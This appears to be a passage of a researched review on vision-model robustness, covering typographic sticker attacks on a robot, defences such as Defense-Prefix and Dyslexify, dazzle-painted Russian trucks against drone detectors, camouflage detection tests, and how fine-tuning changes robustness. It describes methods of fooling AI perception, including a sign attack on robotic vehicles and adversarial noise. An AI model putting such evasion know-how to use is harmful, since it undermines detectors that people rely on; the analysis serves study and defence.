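### A robot that fetches the label

*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tested false detections of this kind on a simulated household robot that had to find a named object, pick it up and carry it elsewhere. A detector called Detic drew boxes around objects, and CLIP scored how well each boxed region matched the target's name. Ordinary objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25 and the real target between 0.28 and 0.30, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.28.

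They then put a sticker with the target's name on a surface near the robot's starting point. In 40 of 59 trials, the robot picked up the wrong thing, and in 37 of those it took the sticker. Raising the threshold would not help, because the sticker scored in the same range as the real object. The robot also stored the false label in its map of the room, so the error lasted after the sticker left the camera's view, and the robot sometimes came back for the sticker later.

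The 59 trials are a small, favourable selection from 1,199. In the others, the robot failed to get the right object to its destination even without a sticker. The researchers also added CLIP to the robot, whose original software relied on Detic alone. They assert that Detic is immune to written labels but did not test this.

### Remedies

In the SCAM test, Westerhoff and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the prompt, but the VLMs' accuracy hardly changed. The prompt still required a one-letter answer, so the test does not show whether a model would do better if it could first describe the object and the writing separately.

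Azuma and Matsui's defence, Defense-Prefix, teaches CLIP one artificial word and places it before every class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". Both encoders stay frozen, and training adjusts only the vector for the new word. It minimises

$$L=L_0+\lambda L_1,$$

where $L_0$ penalises wrong answers on pictures with misleading labels, $L_1$ penalises any change in CLIP's answers on ordinary pictures, and $\lambda$ is 3. Without $L_1$, average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to 55.4%.

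The researchers compared it with two earlier remedies. Materzyńska and colleagues (2022) add a trained layer after CLIP's encoders to separate how things look from how their names are spelled. *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022) describes PAINT, which fine-tunes the image encoder on labelled pictures and then blends the new weights with the old ones. All figures are average accuracies.

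| Method | Ordinary pictures | Digital labels | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Added layer | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

Defense-Prefix reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures the least, but more than a third of the pictures with real labels are still misclassified. The last column also weights three datasets equally, although they contain 110, 171 and 1,000 images. On the largest, Defense-Prefix raised accuracy from 47.2% to 58.0%, compared with 57.6% for the added layer.

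Other remedies switch off the attention heads that pass on information about written words in the image. *Dyslexify* (2025) introduced this approach for CLIP, and it needs no fine-tuning. Liu, Ye and colleagues report that a similar method also improves VLMs' answers to questions about images with misleading text.

The *Dyslexify* paper does not test attacks designed to get around its defence, arguing that written words offer no gradient to follow. This reason is weak because an attacker can try many words, sizes and positions and keep whatever works. Iranmanesh and Liu cite one such attack, CHAI, which optimises both the wording and appearance of a sign and succeeded more than 87% of the time against real robotic vehicles.

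A model that ignores all writing would be useless for many tasks, including reading road signs. *QuISE* (2026) instead proposes editing only the text irrelevant to the user's question. That could deal with an "iPod" note on an apple, but it may not protect a driving model from a planted "no left turn" sign, which is relevant to driving whether or not it is genuine.

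## Camouflaged military vehicles and detectors trained on few images

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks covered in bold black-and-white stripes began to appear on social media. The stripes contain no words, and nobody has reported that they were optimised against a model, as researchers do with the vehicle textures they test in simulators. They are therefore ordinary camouflage, except that they make a truck easier for people to see. If they confuse a detector, the likely cause is distribution shift.

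Nobody seems to have measured whether the stripes work. The closest controlled evidence is a test on photographs of military vehicles under branches, nets and fabric covers.

### The striped trucks

*Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* (Khomenko) relayed a 30 May report by the outlet Defense Express about a single KamAZ truck. Two days later, *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described photographs of two makes, KamAZ and Ural, with at least two patterns, one of roughly straight, zebra-like stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both patterns cover nearly the whole vehicle, including the wheels and tyres.

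The stated purpose of the zebra camouflage comes from pro-Russian bloggers, not the Russian army. In a France 24 report, available in full as Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), one blogger called the paint an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones. A blogger also named the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine has used since the spring.

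According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Ukraine is sending Hornets and other drones against supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front. An operator reportedly selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then strikes it. Aktuálně.cz's *Proč ruské Kamazy vypadají jako zebry* adds that Ukrainian operators trained the guidance on thousands of hours of video of Russian vehicles, but gives no source. None of these reports identifies the vision model, so the trucks aren't evidence for or against either small detectors or large pretrained models.

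Geert De Cubber, who specialises in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns to link colours, patterns and textures with labels. If its training images contain no dazzling patterns, he expects it to perform worse on trucks painted with them. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, agrees that the paint puts the trucks outside the range of images the model learned from. He also expects any one design to work only briefly, because the other side would retrain on thousands of pictures of painted trucks. The painters would then change the pattern, and the swirling design may already be such a change.

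In 2023, Russia began laying old tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Newdick quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, on the effect. She said in 2024 that many computer vision models struggle to recognise a plane from above with tyres on its wings, but she gave no figures.

The British navy introduced "dazzle" paint in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. As Defense Express pointed out, target-recognition software doesn't depend on those measurements, so the paint's record at sea can't predict how well it will work against a detector.

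### Why the paint may not matter

A person can easily recognise a striped truck. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strikes. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's group, the Radionavigation Lab, similarly notes that remote operators still fly the drones. Newdick thinks the paint is so conspicuous that it is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a camera.

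An operator who approves strikes can reject a false alarm from the software, but can catch a truck it missed only by also watching the video. Newdick suggests that the paint is meant for the search phase, not the final approach. Missed trucks would matter more if one operator had to oversee several drones.

Thermal cameras record heat from a vehicle's engine and body. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that the paint would offer very little protection if drones find vehicles mainly with these cameras. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said how well the paint works depends on how the drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint itself reduces the heat signature.

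Even if the paint works at first, detectors may later be retrained to recognize it. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an article from *The Economist*, predicts that striped trucks will enter the training data once they are common enough. It also reports that some Russian drones now have dazzle paint, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify. Brave1 claims that Ukraine is adapting faster than Russia.

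The stripes could even make a vehicle easier to detect. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so a drone's model could be trained to detect the pattern itself. Marijan warns that training too aggressively on the pattern might make the model flag a civilian vehicle with a similar-looking logo.

None of these reports measured the paint's effect. One of the bloggers who reported the paint doubted that it would affect modern algorithms at all. In Gazzetta.gr's *Το καμουφλάζ «ζέβρα» της Ρωσίας*, the Ukrainian drone commander Mykola Kolesnyk promises to burn the trucks however they are painted, but he would probably say that whether or not the paint worked. Even a count of destroyed trucks would mean little unless we also knew how many painted and unpainted trucks had used the same roads.

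Anyone with the photographs could easily test whether stripes affect small detectors and zero-shot models differently. They could run several models of each kind on the photographs, then use an image editor to replace the stripes with plain green and run the same models again. This would keep the viewpoint and background fixed, though it wouldn't show what a Hornet does. Nobody seems to have published such a test, at least in English.

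### A test on real camouflage

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and Radboud University report a controlled test. They fine-tuned a detector on uncamouflaged military vehicles and tested it on camouflaged ones. The detector, MM Grounding DINO, is an open-vocabulary model with a Swin-T backbone that had already been broadly pretrained on Objects365, GoldG, GRIT-9M and V3Det.

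The fine-tuning set had only 360 photographs, 24 for each of 15 vehicle types. Stein and colleagues could find photographs of camouflaged vehicles for only seven of those types: the CV90, PzH 2000, M1A2, T-90, Leopard 2, M109 and Fennek. The camouflaged test set has 93 photographs with foliage, 141 with netting and 69 with multispectral camouflage, a covering designed to work in infrared as well as visible light. For comparison, they used 190 photographs of the same seven types without camouflage.

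They also tried adding artificially camouflaged pictures to the training set. They used an image-editing model to add branches, a net or a multispectral cover to each training photograph, instructing it to leave the vehicle and scene unchanged. This produced three edited pictures for every original, 1,080 in all. The main comparison used two editors, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2 Dev.

As a control, the researchers drew black bars over 20 to 40% of each original photograph. The bars hide parts of the vehicle but do not look like camouflage, so if they helped as much as the edited pictures did, the realism of the edits would not matter.

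The table gives mean AP over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, averaged over three training runs. A quarter of the training mixture was artificial in every row except the first and last.

| Training images | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
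| With Flux edits | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| With Qwen edits | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| With edits from a fine-tuned Qwen | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| The same, half artificial | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

When the detector was trained without artificial images, camouflage lowered its score by 29.8 points, or about a third. That is a large loss for a model with such broad pretraining, and no optimiser was used to design the camouflage. The standard deviation between training runs was around two points, so chance in training can't explain the loss.

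Factors other than camouflage may have caused some of the loss. The camouflaged and uncamouflaged photographs show different scenes, so they may also differ in angle, background or how much of the vehicle is in the frame. Stein and colleagues also chose the version of each detector that did best on uncamouflaged validation images, which they acknowledge is a poor way to select a detector for camouflage.

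Multispectral covers reduced the detector's performance the least. Stein and colleagues attribute this to the covers mostly changing a vehicle's surface and leaving its outline intact, whereas foliage and nets break up the outline. The choice of vehicles may also have made identification easier. The multispectral photographs show only the Fennek, M1A2, CV90 and Leopard, and leave out the PzH 2000 and M109, two self-propelled howitzers that are easy to confuse with each other.

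### What the artificial pictures recovered

Adding Qwen's edited images to the training data raised the score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering 44% of the loss caused by camouflage. The score without camouflage stayed about the same. The detector saw no real photographs of camouflaged vehicles in training, so the gain is good evidence that unfamiliar appearance caused much of the loss.

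The black bars recovered 5.8 points, nearly half as much as Qwen's edits. A detector that recognises a howitzer mainly by its barrel will fail when a net covers the barrel. Training with the bars forces it to learn other cues. Adding the bars to Qwen's edits gave no further gain, probably because the edited pictures already hide parts of the vehicle. The realistic edits outperformed the bars most clearly on foliage, by 15.6 points.

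Artificial training images helped only when they resembled the real camouflage. Neither editor produced a convincing multispectral cover from a text description, and adding their images to the training data lowered the detector's score on real multispectral covers. Stein and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen on a few real photographs, including 14 of multispectral covers. Each photograph had to be paired with a picture of the same vehicle without its cover. None existed, so the researchers had Qwen remove the cover from each photograph and then trained it to put the cover back. When half the detector's training images were artificial, it scored 79.8 on multispectral covers, 4.4 points higher than the detector trained only on real photographs. The artificial images helped less with foliage and netting.

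Using too many artificial images made the detector worse. When trained only on images edited by Flux, it scored 30.0 on camouflaged vehicles and 28.4 on uncamouflaged ones, apparently because it had learned to recognise editing flaws that real photographs don't have. The one-quarter share was the one that scored best on the test images themselves, so the main reported gain may be slightly too high.

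These results suggest that retraining against a new paint scheme could take less material than Humphreys assumes. If an image editor can paint convincing stripes, a developer could make the training pictures from existing photographs of plain trucks. If it can't, a dozen or so real photographs might be enough to teach it to. This is only an extrapolation, because Stein and colleagues tested coverings, not paint, and used close-up images of the vehicles. Training with black bars may also help against patterns nobody has seen yet, since the bars improved the score without imitating any particular camouflage.

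The best general-purpose mixture still left the camouflaged score 17.8 points below the uncamouflaged one. Training may not be able to close all of that gap. If a net hides every feature that separates an M109 from a PzH 2000, the photograph lacks the information needed to tell them apart. Asking experts to name the vehicles in the same photographs would show how much of the gap comes from missing information and how much from the detector.

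### Finding a vehicle and naming its type

Most of the vehicles in Stein and colleagues' photographs are large and plainly visible, even under camouflage, so the researchers say the main difficulty was telling similar types apart rather than finding them. Six of the seven types have tracks, a hull, a turret and a barrel.

Mean AP combines locating a vehicle with identifying its type, because a box only counts if it has the right label. If the detector draws a perfect box around a netted Leopard 2 but labels it an M1A2, the result counts as both a missed Leopard 2 and a false M1A2. Suppose that in 100 photographs of netted vehicles, the detector draws a good box in 97 and gives the right type in 62. It would be excellent at finding armoured vehicles but mediocre at identifying their type, and someone who read only the type score might think that the nets had hidden more than a third of the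 vehicles.

Stein and colleagues don't report a score for finding vehicles regardless of type, so their explanation is based on how the photographs look. They could test it by treating all 15 labels as one class and recalculating AP. If the loss under camouflage nearly disappeared, their explanation would be right.

To put boxes on the edited pictures, they ran Grounding DINO zero-shot and then corrected false or missing boxes by eye, so they presumably found it good enough at locating camouflaged vehicles to save work. They don't report how many boxes needed correction. They took the type labels from the original photographs because they already knew the vehicle types there, so the fact that they didn't use the model for this doesn't show that it would have named the types wrongly.

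Claims about zero-shot models need to distinguish recognising a truck from recognising its type. Broad pretraining data includes trucks in many colours and liveries, so a model trained on it may well recognise a striped Ural as a truck. Recognising it as a Ural is much harder, because the model must have learned that name from pictures, and the features that identify a Ural must remain visible. Even without camouflage, Grounding DINO did much worse zero-shot on rare categories than on common ones.

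A comparison could easily confuse finding vehicles with naming their types. If a zero-shot model prompted with "truck" keeps nearly all its accuracy under camouflage, while a detector fine-tuned to distinguish 15 types loses a third, the zero-shot model will look far more robust, but its task was easier. A fair test would evaluate both models on each task and report the two results separately.

In Stein and colleagues' test, broad pretraining was not enough to keep MM Grounding DINO reliable at naming vehicle types it had only seen uncovered. Fine-tuning on 360 pictures may have taught it to rely on fewer cues, but the test can't show this because Stein and colleagues give no zero-shot score for either task. They also tested no other detector, so it is unknown whether a small YOLO model trained on the same pictures would have lost more than 30 points.

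In Ukraine, a detector often has to distinguish military trucks from civilian ones as well as find them. RFE/RL notes that both kinds of vehicle use the roads where drones search for targets. De Cubber argues that a military model should therefore stay narrow, so that one trained on military buses does not generalise to school buses. A model that recognised every truck regardless of its paint would withstand the stripes but would still be dangerous to use on these roads.

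### Where a small detector and people disagree

Ordinary camouflage is usually meant to deceive people, and it may not affect a detector in the same way. TNO researchers Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025) tested this with camouflaged people instead of vehicles. In *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, they examined whether YOLOv4-tiny, a small closed-set detector, could replace the slow and expensive human trials that armies use to compare camouflage.

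In the most informative experiment, researchers used software to paste a man into photographs of Dutch dunes and an Amsterdam street. His suit took its colours from one of the two places, either as a single average colour or as a fractal pattern, which mixes coarse and fine detail much as natural scenes do. Some versions also had shading that brought out the folds and limbs. The researchers moved the figure around the scene, shrank it with distance, and recorded YOLO's confidence that it was a person.

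Six people then looked at 64 of the pictures, four times each. They pressed a key as soon as they found the man, which gave a search time. Next they looked far to one side of him and moved their gaze closer until they could recognise a person out of the corner of the eye. They had to look closer to him when the camouflage was better.

Van der Burg and colleagues found a strong overall match between YOLO's confidence and the human results. YOLO's average confidence was 0.55 for the fractal suit and 0.85 for the plain one. These averages don't show how many figures an operator would have missed at a fixed threshold. The study also had only six human observers, two of whom co-wrote it.

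YOLO's results no longer matched people's at close range, where high-contrast patterns that break up the shape of the body affected YOLO more. With the fractal suit in dune colours, YOLO's confidence in the street scene rose as the man moved further away. The researchers think this is because they generated the pattern for the suit as a whole, without regard to arms and legs, so the detector no longer recognised the figure as a person when it was large in the image. Shading raised YOLO's confidence at close range and made no difference far away, which fits that explanation.

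This result is the best available support for the idea behind the striped trucks, that a pattern can break up a shape for a detector while a person still recognises it easily. The support is indirect, because the test used one small detector and people, not vehicles. The effect also seems to depend on distance. When the figure was small in the picture, the fractal suit worked about as well as a plain one, so stripes on a truck might matter little until a drone's camera shows the truck in some detail.

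A truck on a supply road is also at a disadvantage because it moves. Van der Burg and colleagues used only still pictures because earlier research had shown that motion reveals camouflaged objects to both people and machines. Motion would help a drone notice the truck, but it would not show whether the truck is military.

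## What fine-tuning does to a pretrained model's robustness

Fine-tuning on 360 photographs may have removed some of the robustness that Stein and colleagues' detector gained from broad pretraining. There is good evidence that fine-tuning can reduce robustness to distribution shift. There is much less evidence that it reduces robustness to optimised attacks, and no study seems to have measured a physical attack on the same large model before and after ordinary fine-tuning.

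### Gains on ImageNet, losses elsewhere

The concern comes from two studies of image classifiers, neither of which involved an attacker. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, then tested it on five datasets that show ImageNet's classes in other ways. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly. The last column gives results for a remedy that averages the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning.

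| Test pictures | Zero-shot | Fully fine-tuned | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of the ImageNet test set | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R, paintings, sculptures and the like | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet, objects in varied scenes | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that fooled an older network | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
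| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by almost 10 points on ImageNet but lowered it by almost 5 on the shifted test sets. The exception was ImageNet-V2, the shifted set most similar to the training images, where fine-tuning improved accuracy.

ImageNet accuracy was a poor indicator of how much robustness a model lost in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a smaller CLIP model at two learning rates produced versions that differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under distribution shift, so a developer could not have relied on ImageNet scores to choose the more robust one.

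*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared full fine-tuning with training only the output layer, which turns the backbone's features into class scores. The comparison used six training datasets and ten test sets whose images differed in kind from the training images. For example, one model was trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. Another was trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings.

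| What the researchers trained | Accuracy, familiar pictures | Accuracy, shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning did better than training only the output layer on familiar pictures, but worse under shift. Much of the 7-point gap under shift comes from three of the ten test sets. On DomainNet, the dataset with the sketches, full fine-tuning scored 55.5% and training only the output layer scored 79.7%. Training only the output layer also led by about 18 points each on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and by 3 to 6 points on five other sets. It did worse than full fine-tuning on the two sets closest to their training data.

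Kumar and colleagues' baseline also differs from Wortsman and colleagues'. It is a model with a newly trained output layer, which has already been adapted to the task, so Kumar and colleagues' figures compare two ways of adapting a model. Only Wortsman and colleagues' figures show accuracy falling below the original model's.

### A two-layer model of the damage

Kumar and colleagues explain the loss with a network simple enough to analyse exactly. A feature layer $B$ multiplies the input $x$, and an output layer $v$ turns the features into a prediction $v^\top Bx$. Training lowers the squared error over the examples $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$:

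$$L=\sum_i e_i^2,\qquad e_i=v^\top Bx_i-y_i,\qquad \nabla_B L=2\sum_i e_i\,v\,x_i^\top.$$

Every term in the gradient $\nabla_B L$ has $x_i^\top$ as its last factor, where $x_i$ is a training input. Let $u$ be a direction orthogonal to all the training inputs, so that $x_i^\top u=0$ for every $i$. Then $(\nabla_B L)\,u=0$, so fine-tuning never changes the features $Bu$. It does change the features of the training inputs, and the output layer adapts to those changes. For an input along $u$, the network therefore applies the adapted output layer to the original features.

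The effect appears even in an invented example with two inputs, where $x_1$ measures an object's texture, $x_2$ measures its outline, and the correct answer is $2x_1+2x_2$. The network has one feature, $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, and one output weight, $v$. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, with $b_1=b_2=1$, so the network only needs to learn $v=2$. The training data contain only $x=(1,0)$, which has texture but no outline, and the correct answer for it is 2.

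If $v$ starts at zero and training takes very small steps, each step adds the same amount to $v^2$ and $b_1^2$, so $b_1^2-v^2$ stays at 1. Training stops when $vb_1=2$, at about $v=1.25$ and $b_1=1.60$.

| Stage | $v$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Output for texture alone (correct: 2) | Output for outline alone (correct: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning, midway | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
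| Full fine-tuning, end | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Output layer only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Full fine-tuning fits the training example perfectly but gives 1.25 for an outline instead of the correct 2. Part of the needed increase goes into $b_1$, which has no effect on outlines, so $v$ stops growing too early. Training only the output layer leaves the feature intact and gives the correct output for both inputs.

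Stopping earlier doesn't help in this model, because the output for an outline is even lower midway through fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues found much the same in real networks. Even when they picked the learning rate and stopping point that did best on the shifted pictures, full fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy on them, compared with 67.1% for training only the output layer.

Direct measurements of the features support the theory less clearly. On a set of animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar pictures by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted pictures by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, presumably because a polar bear shares many visual features with the black bears in the training set.

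The theory also attributes the loss of robustness to an output layer that starts from random or zero weights, but this can't be the whole cause. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP starting from its own zero-shot output layer, built from the class names, and the model still lost accuracy under distribution shift. With that layer, CLIP misclassified almost a quarter of the ImageNet pictures before fine-tuning, and those errors were enough to change the features.

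### Remedies for ordinary fine-tuning

The simplest remedy, which follows from the two-layer model, is to train the output layer first, so that most of the error is gone before the other layers begin to change. In the example above, $v$ would reach 2, the error would be zero, and further training would not change $b_1$. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, this order gave the best average accuracy on both familiar and shifted pictures. On the animal pictures, it reduced the movement of the features to about 0.001.

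Wortsman and colleagues' remedy, WiSE-FT, leaves fine-tuning as it is and then averages the model with its original version. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned ones, the final weights are

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.20 to 0.30 goes to 0.25. The result is a single network that costs no more to run. For the large CLIP model it beat both the original and the fine-tuned version on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets. (PAINT, the remedy for misleading written words, uses the same averaging.)

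It is surprising that averaging the weights of a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version works, because averaging two networks trained separately from random weights usually gives a network no better than guessing. But fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, and accuracy apparently stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models is easier to understand when only the output layer has changed, because it is then the same as averaging their scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot model was more confident on most shifted test sets. When the two disagree, the average tends to follow the more confident model, which is usually the one better suited to the image.

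A developer can also fine-tune a model by training only a small number of weights. LoRA, a common method, freezes a weight matrix and adds a correction to it, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a correction of rank 8, LoRA trains 12,288 weights instead of 589,824.

The evidence that small updates protect against natural shift is mixed. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand et al., 2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods on DomainNet, using a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Full fine-tuning had the highest accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture (73%), and training only the output layer had the lowest (61%). LoRA and the other light methods were close to full fine-tuning.

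This is the reverse of Kumar and colleagues' result on the same dataset. The quality of the pretrained features may explain the difference. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, training only the output layer is better only if the pretrained features already suit the shifted pictures, and in their tests full fine-tuning could do better with a weaker backbone. Li and colleagues also trained on each of six kinds of picture in turn and reported the highest accuracy reached at any point in training. Whether fine-tuning reduces robustness to natural shift therefore depends on the backbone and on how much the new pictures differ from those used in pretraining.

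### Detectors fine-tuned on a few hundred images

The 2021 and 2022 studies tested only classifiers. Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Losing the name before the box*, tested detectors before and after fine-tuning. Each of their datasets had 185 training images and 62 test images. They then went back to ordinary COCO photographs and examined 21,861 objects from classes not labelled in the new datasets.

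The main measure, coverage, is the share of these objects for which at least one of the detector's 300 highest-ranked boxes overlaps the true box closely enough, regardless of class name. The table shows results for the 22-class dataset tabletop-22. OWLv2 is an open-vocabulary detector, and the other three are closed-set detectors that had learned COCO's classes.

| Detector | Mean AP on the new dataset, after fine-tuning | Coverage lost on COCO, IoU 0.5 | Coverage lost on COCO, IoU 0.7 |
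|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 79.8 | 20.0 points | 52.2 points |
| Faster R-CNN | 84.8 | 10.0 points | 17.7 points |
| YOLOX | 80.7 | 9.7 points | 12.9 points |
| RF-DETR | 91.0 | 1.3 points | 5.1 points |

Fine-tuning raised OWLv2's score on the new dataset from 63.8 to 79.8, but its AP on COCO fell from 55.6 to 7.2. A developer who tested it only on the new dataset would have missed this drop. The model could still draw rough boxes around 78% of the COCO objects (at an IoU of 0.5), but it could no longer classify most of the objects correctly.

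Fine-tuning also made OWLv2 worse on COCO objects from classes that tabletop-22 names, so the loss may matter even to a developer who needs only those classes. At an IoU of 0.7, its coverage of these objects fell from 91.2% to 49.0%. The detector had improved on the same classes in another setting, but it drew less accurate boxes around them in COCO images.

The detector often still proposed the lost boxes but ranked them lower. When Bui and colleagues counted all 8,400 boxes that YOLOX proposes instead of its top 300, the loss at an IoU of 0.5 shrank from 10.5 points to 0.8. A patch that hides objects by lowering their scores might therefore need to lower them less in an unfamiliar setting, though the study didn't test any attacks.

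Fine-tuning mainly damaged abilities the detectors already had. On three of the architectures, coverage fell by 3 to 9 points for classes in their pretraining and rose by 3 to 5 points for classes they had never learned. A small detector without broad pretraining would have fewer existing abilities for fine-tuning to damage.

Two of the remedies for classifiers also worked for detectors. Training only two of OWLv2's vision layers lowered its coverage at an IoU of 0.7 from 90.1% to 88.8%, whereas full training lowered it to 37.8%. Mixing a quarter of the original weights back in ($\alpha=0.75$ in the formula above) improved coverage for every detector and dataset the researchers tried, and lowered accuracy on the new dataset by at most 2.5 points. For this to work, they also had to mix in the stored averages that some layers use to rescale their inputs.

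Two versions of the same detector can be equally accurate on a new dataset and still differ in how many COCO objects they cover. Bui and colleagues produced two YOLOX models that both scored 18.16 mean AP on a harder dataset, but one covered 61% of the COCO objects at an IoU of 0.7 and the other covered 73%.

Pathak and colleagues saw a similar loss in GLIP. Fully fine-tuning it on driving scenes helped it in bad weather but left it poor on ordinary COCO photographs. Their small trainable additions reduced the COCO score much less. So fine-tuning can make a detector more robust to shifts near its new task but less robust to shifts further away.

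### Optimised attacks on fine-tuned classifiers

Li and colleagues also tested how fine-tuning affects resistance to optimised attacks, which the evidence above doesn't show. They used 231 fine-tuned models in all. Their attack was digital and followed the model's own gradients for 15 steps, changing each colour value by at most 1 in total on a scale of 0 to 255. They ran it repeatedly during fine-tuning to track how accuracy under attack changed.

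On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, the model's accuracy on clean pictures reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy under attack rose to about 25% by step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training while its accuracy on clean pictures was still improving.

Robustness declined more gradually on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes all appear in the pretraining data, and more steeply on a dataset of 200 bird species. Li and colleagues think that distinguishing similar species forces a model to rely on fragile details. If they are right, a detector that must tell a Leopard 2 from an M1A2 may lose more robustness than one that only has to find tanks.

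They offer a simplified model of this fragility. A classifier chooses between two classes by adding up $n$ weak cues. Each cue points towards the correct class by an average of $\eta$, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The sum is correct with probability $\Phi(\eta\sqrt n)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, so 99% accuracy requires

$$\eta\ge\frac{2.33}{\sqrt n}.$$

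With 100 cues, each must average at least 0.233, while with 10,000 cues an average of 0.0233 is enough. If an attacker can push every cue 0.05 in the wrong direction, the classifier with 100 cues still gets about 97% right. The one with 10,000 cues gets less than 1% right, because the push is larger than the cues' average.

Li and colleagues argue that updating more weights lets a model use more cues, each weaker. They assume this in their theoretical model, so it shows why such a change would be harmful but not that fine-tuning causes it. Their comparison of fine-tuning methods gives no simple rule either. They scored each method by the best combinations of clean and attacked accuracy it reached. On Caltech256, full fine-tuning scored 0.26, below the best lightweight method (0.34) but above LoRA (0.23), even though they say full fine-tuning did worse than the others on every dataset.

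The experiment shows that long fine-tuning left the Vision Transformer less robust than short fine-tuning did. It doesn't show that the pretrained model was more robust than the final one, because the pretrained model had no output layer for Caltech256 and couldn't classify the pictures at all.

Pretrained models may already have no robustness to stronger digital attacks, in which case fine-tuning can't make them less robust. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that the original CLIP has no resistance when each colour value may change by 2 or 4 out of 255. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists an ordinary pretrained model that scored 86.1% on clean images from CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset, and 0% under each of four attacks. Fine-tuning could reduce robustness to physical patches more,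 because the patches in Liang and colleagues' benchmark failed most of the time against several pretrained models.

Fine-tuning can look like a defence when the attacker has only the public version of a model. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes noise optimised on three public image models and used against fine-tuned copies of them. The noise lost much of its effect on fully fine-tuned copies, but LoRA gave too little protection to count as a defence. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) reports a similar difference for models whose pretraining included attacked images. Attacks succeeded almost 10% more often after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, although clean accuracy was about the same.

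LoRA did better in a test where the attacker had no copy of the target model. *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification* (2024) compares parameter-efficient tuning methods under adversarial noise generated on copies of the model that had been tuned in different ways. LoRA kept the highest average accuracy, 50.75%, but the next two methods were only 2 to 3 points behind.

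These results come from transferred attacks, so they measure how far a model has moved from the attacker's copy. Staying close to the original weights helps preserve a model's general abilities but leaves it exposed to attacks that anyone can prepare on the public version. Full fine-tuning reduces this exposure but doesn't necessarily make the model harder to attack directly.

### The missing physical test

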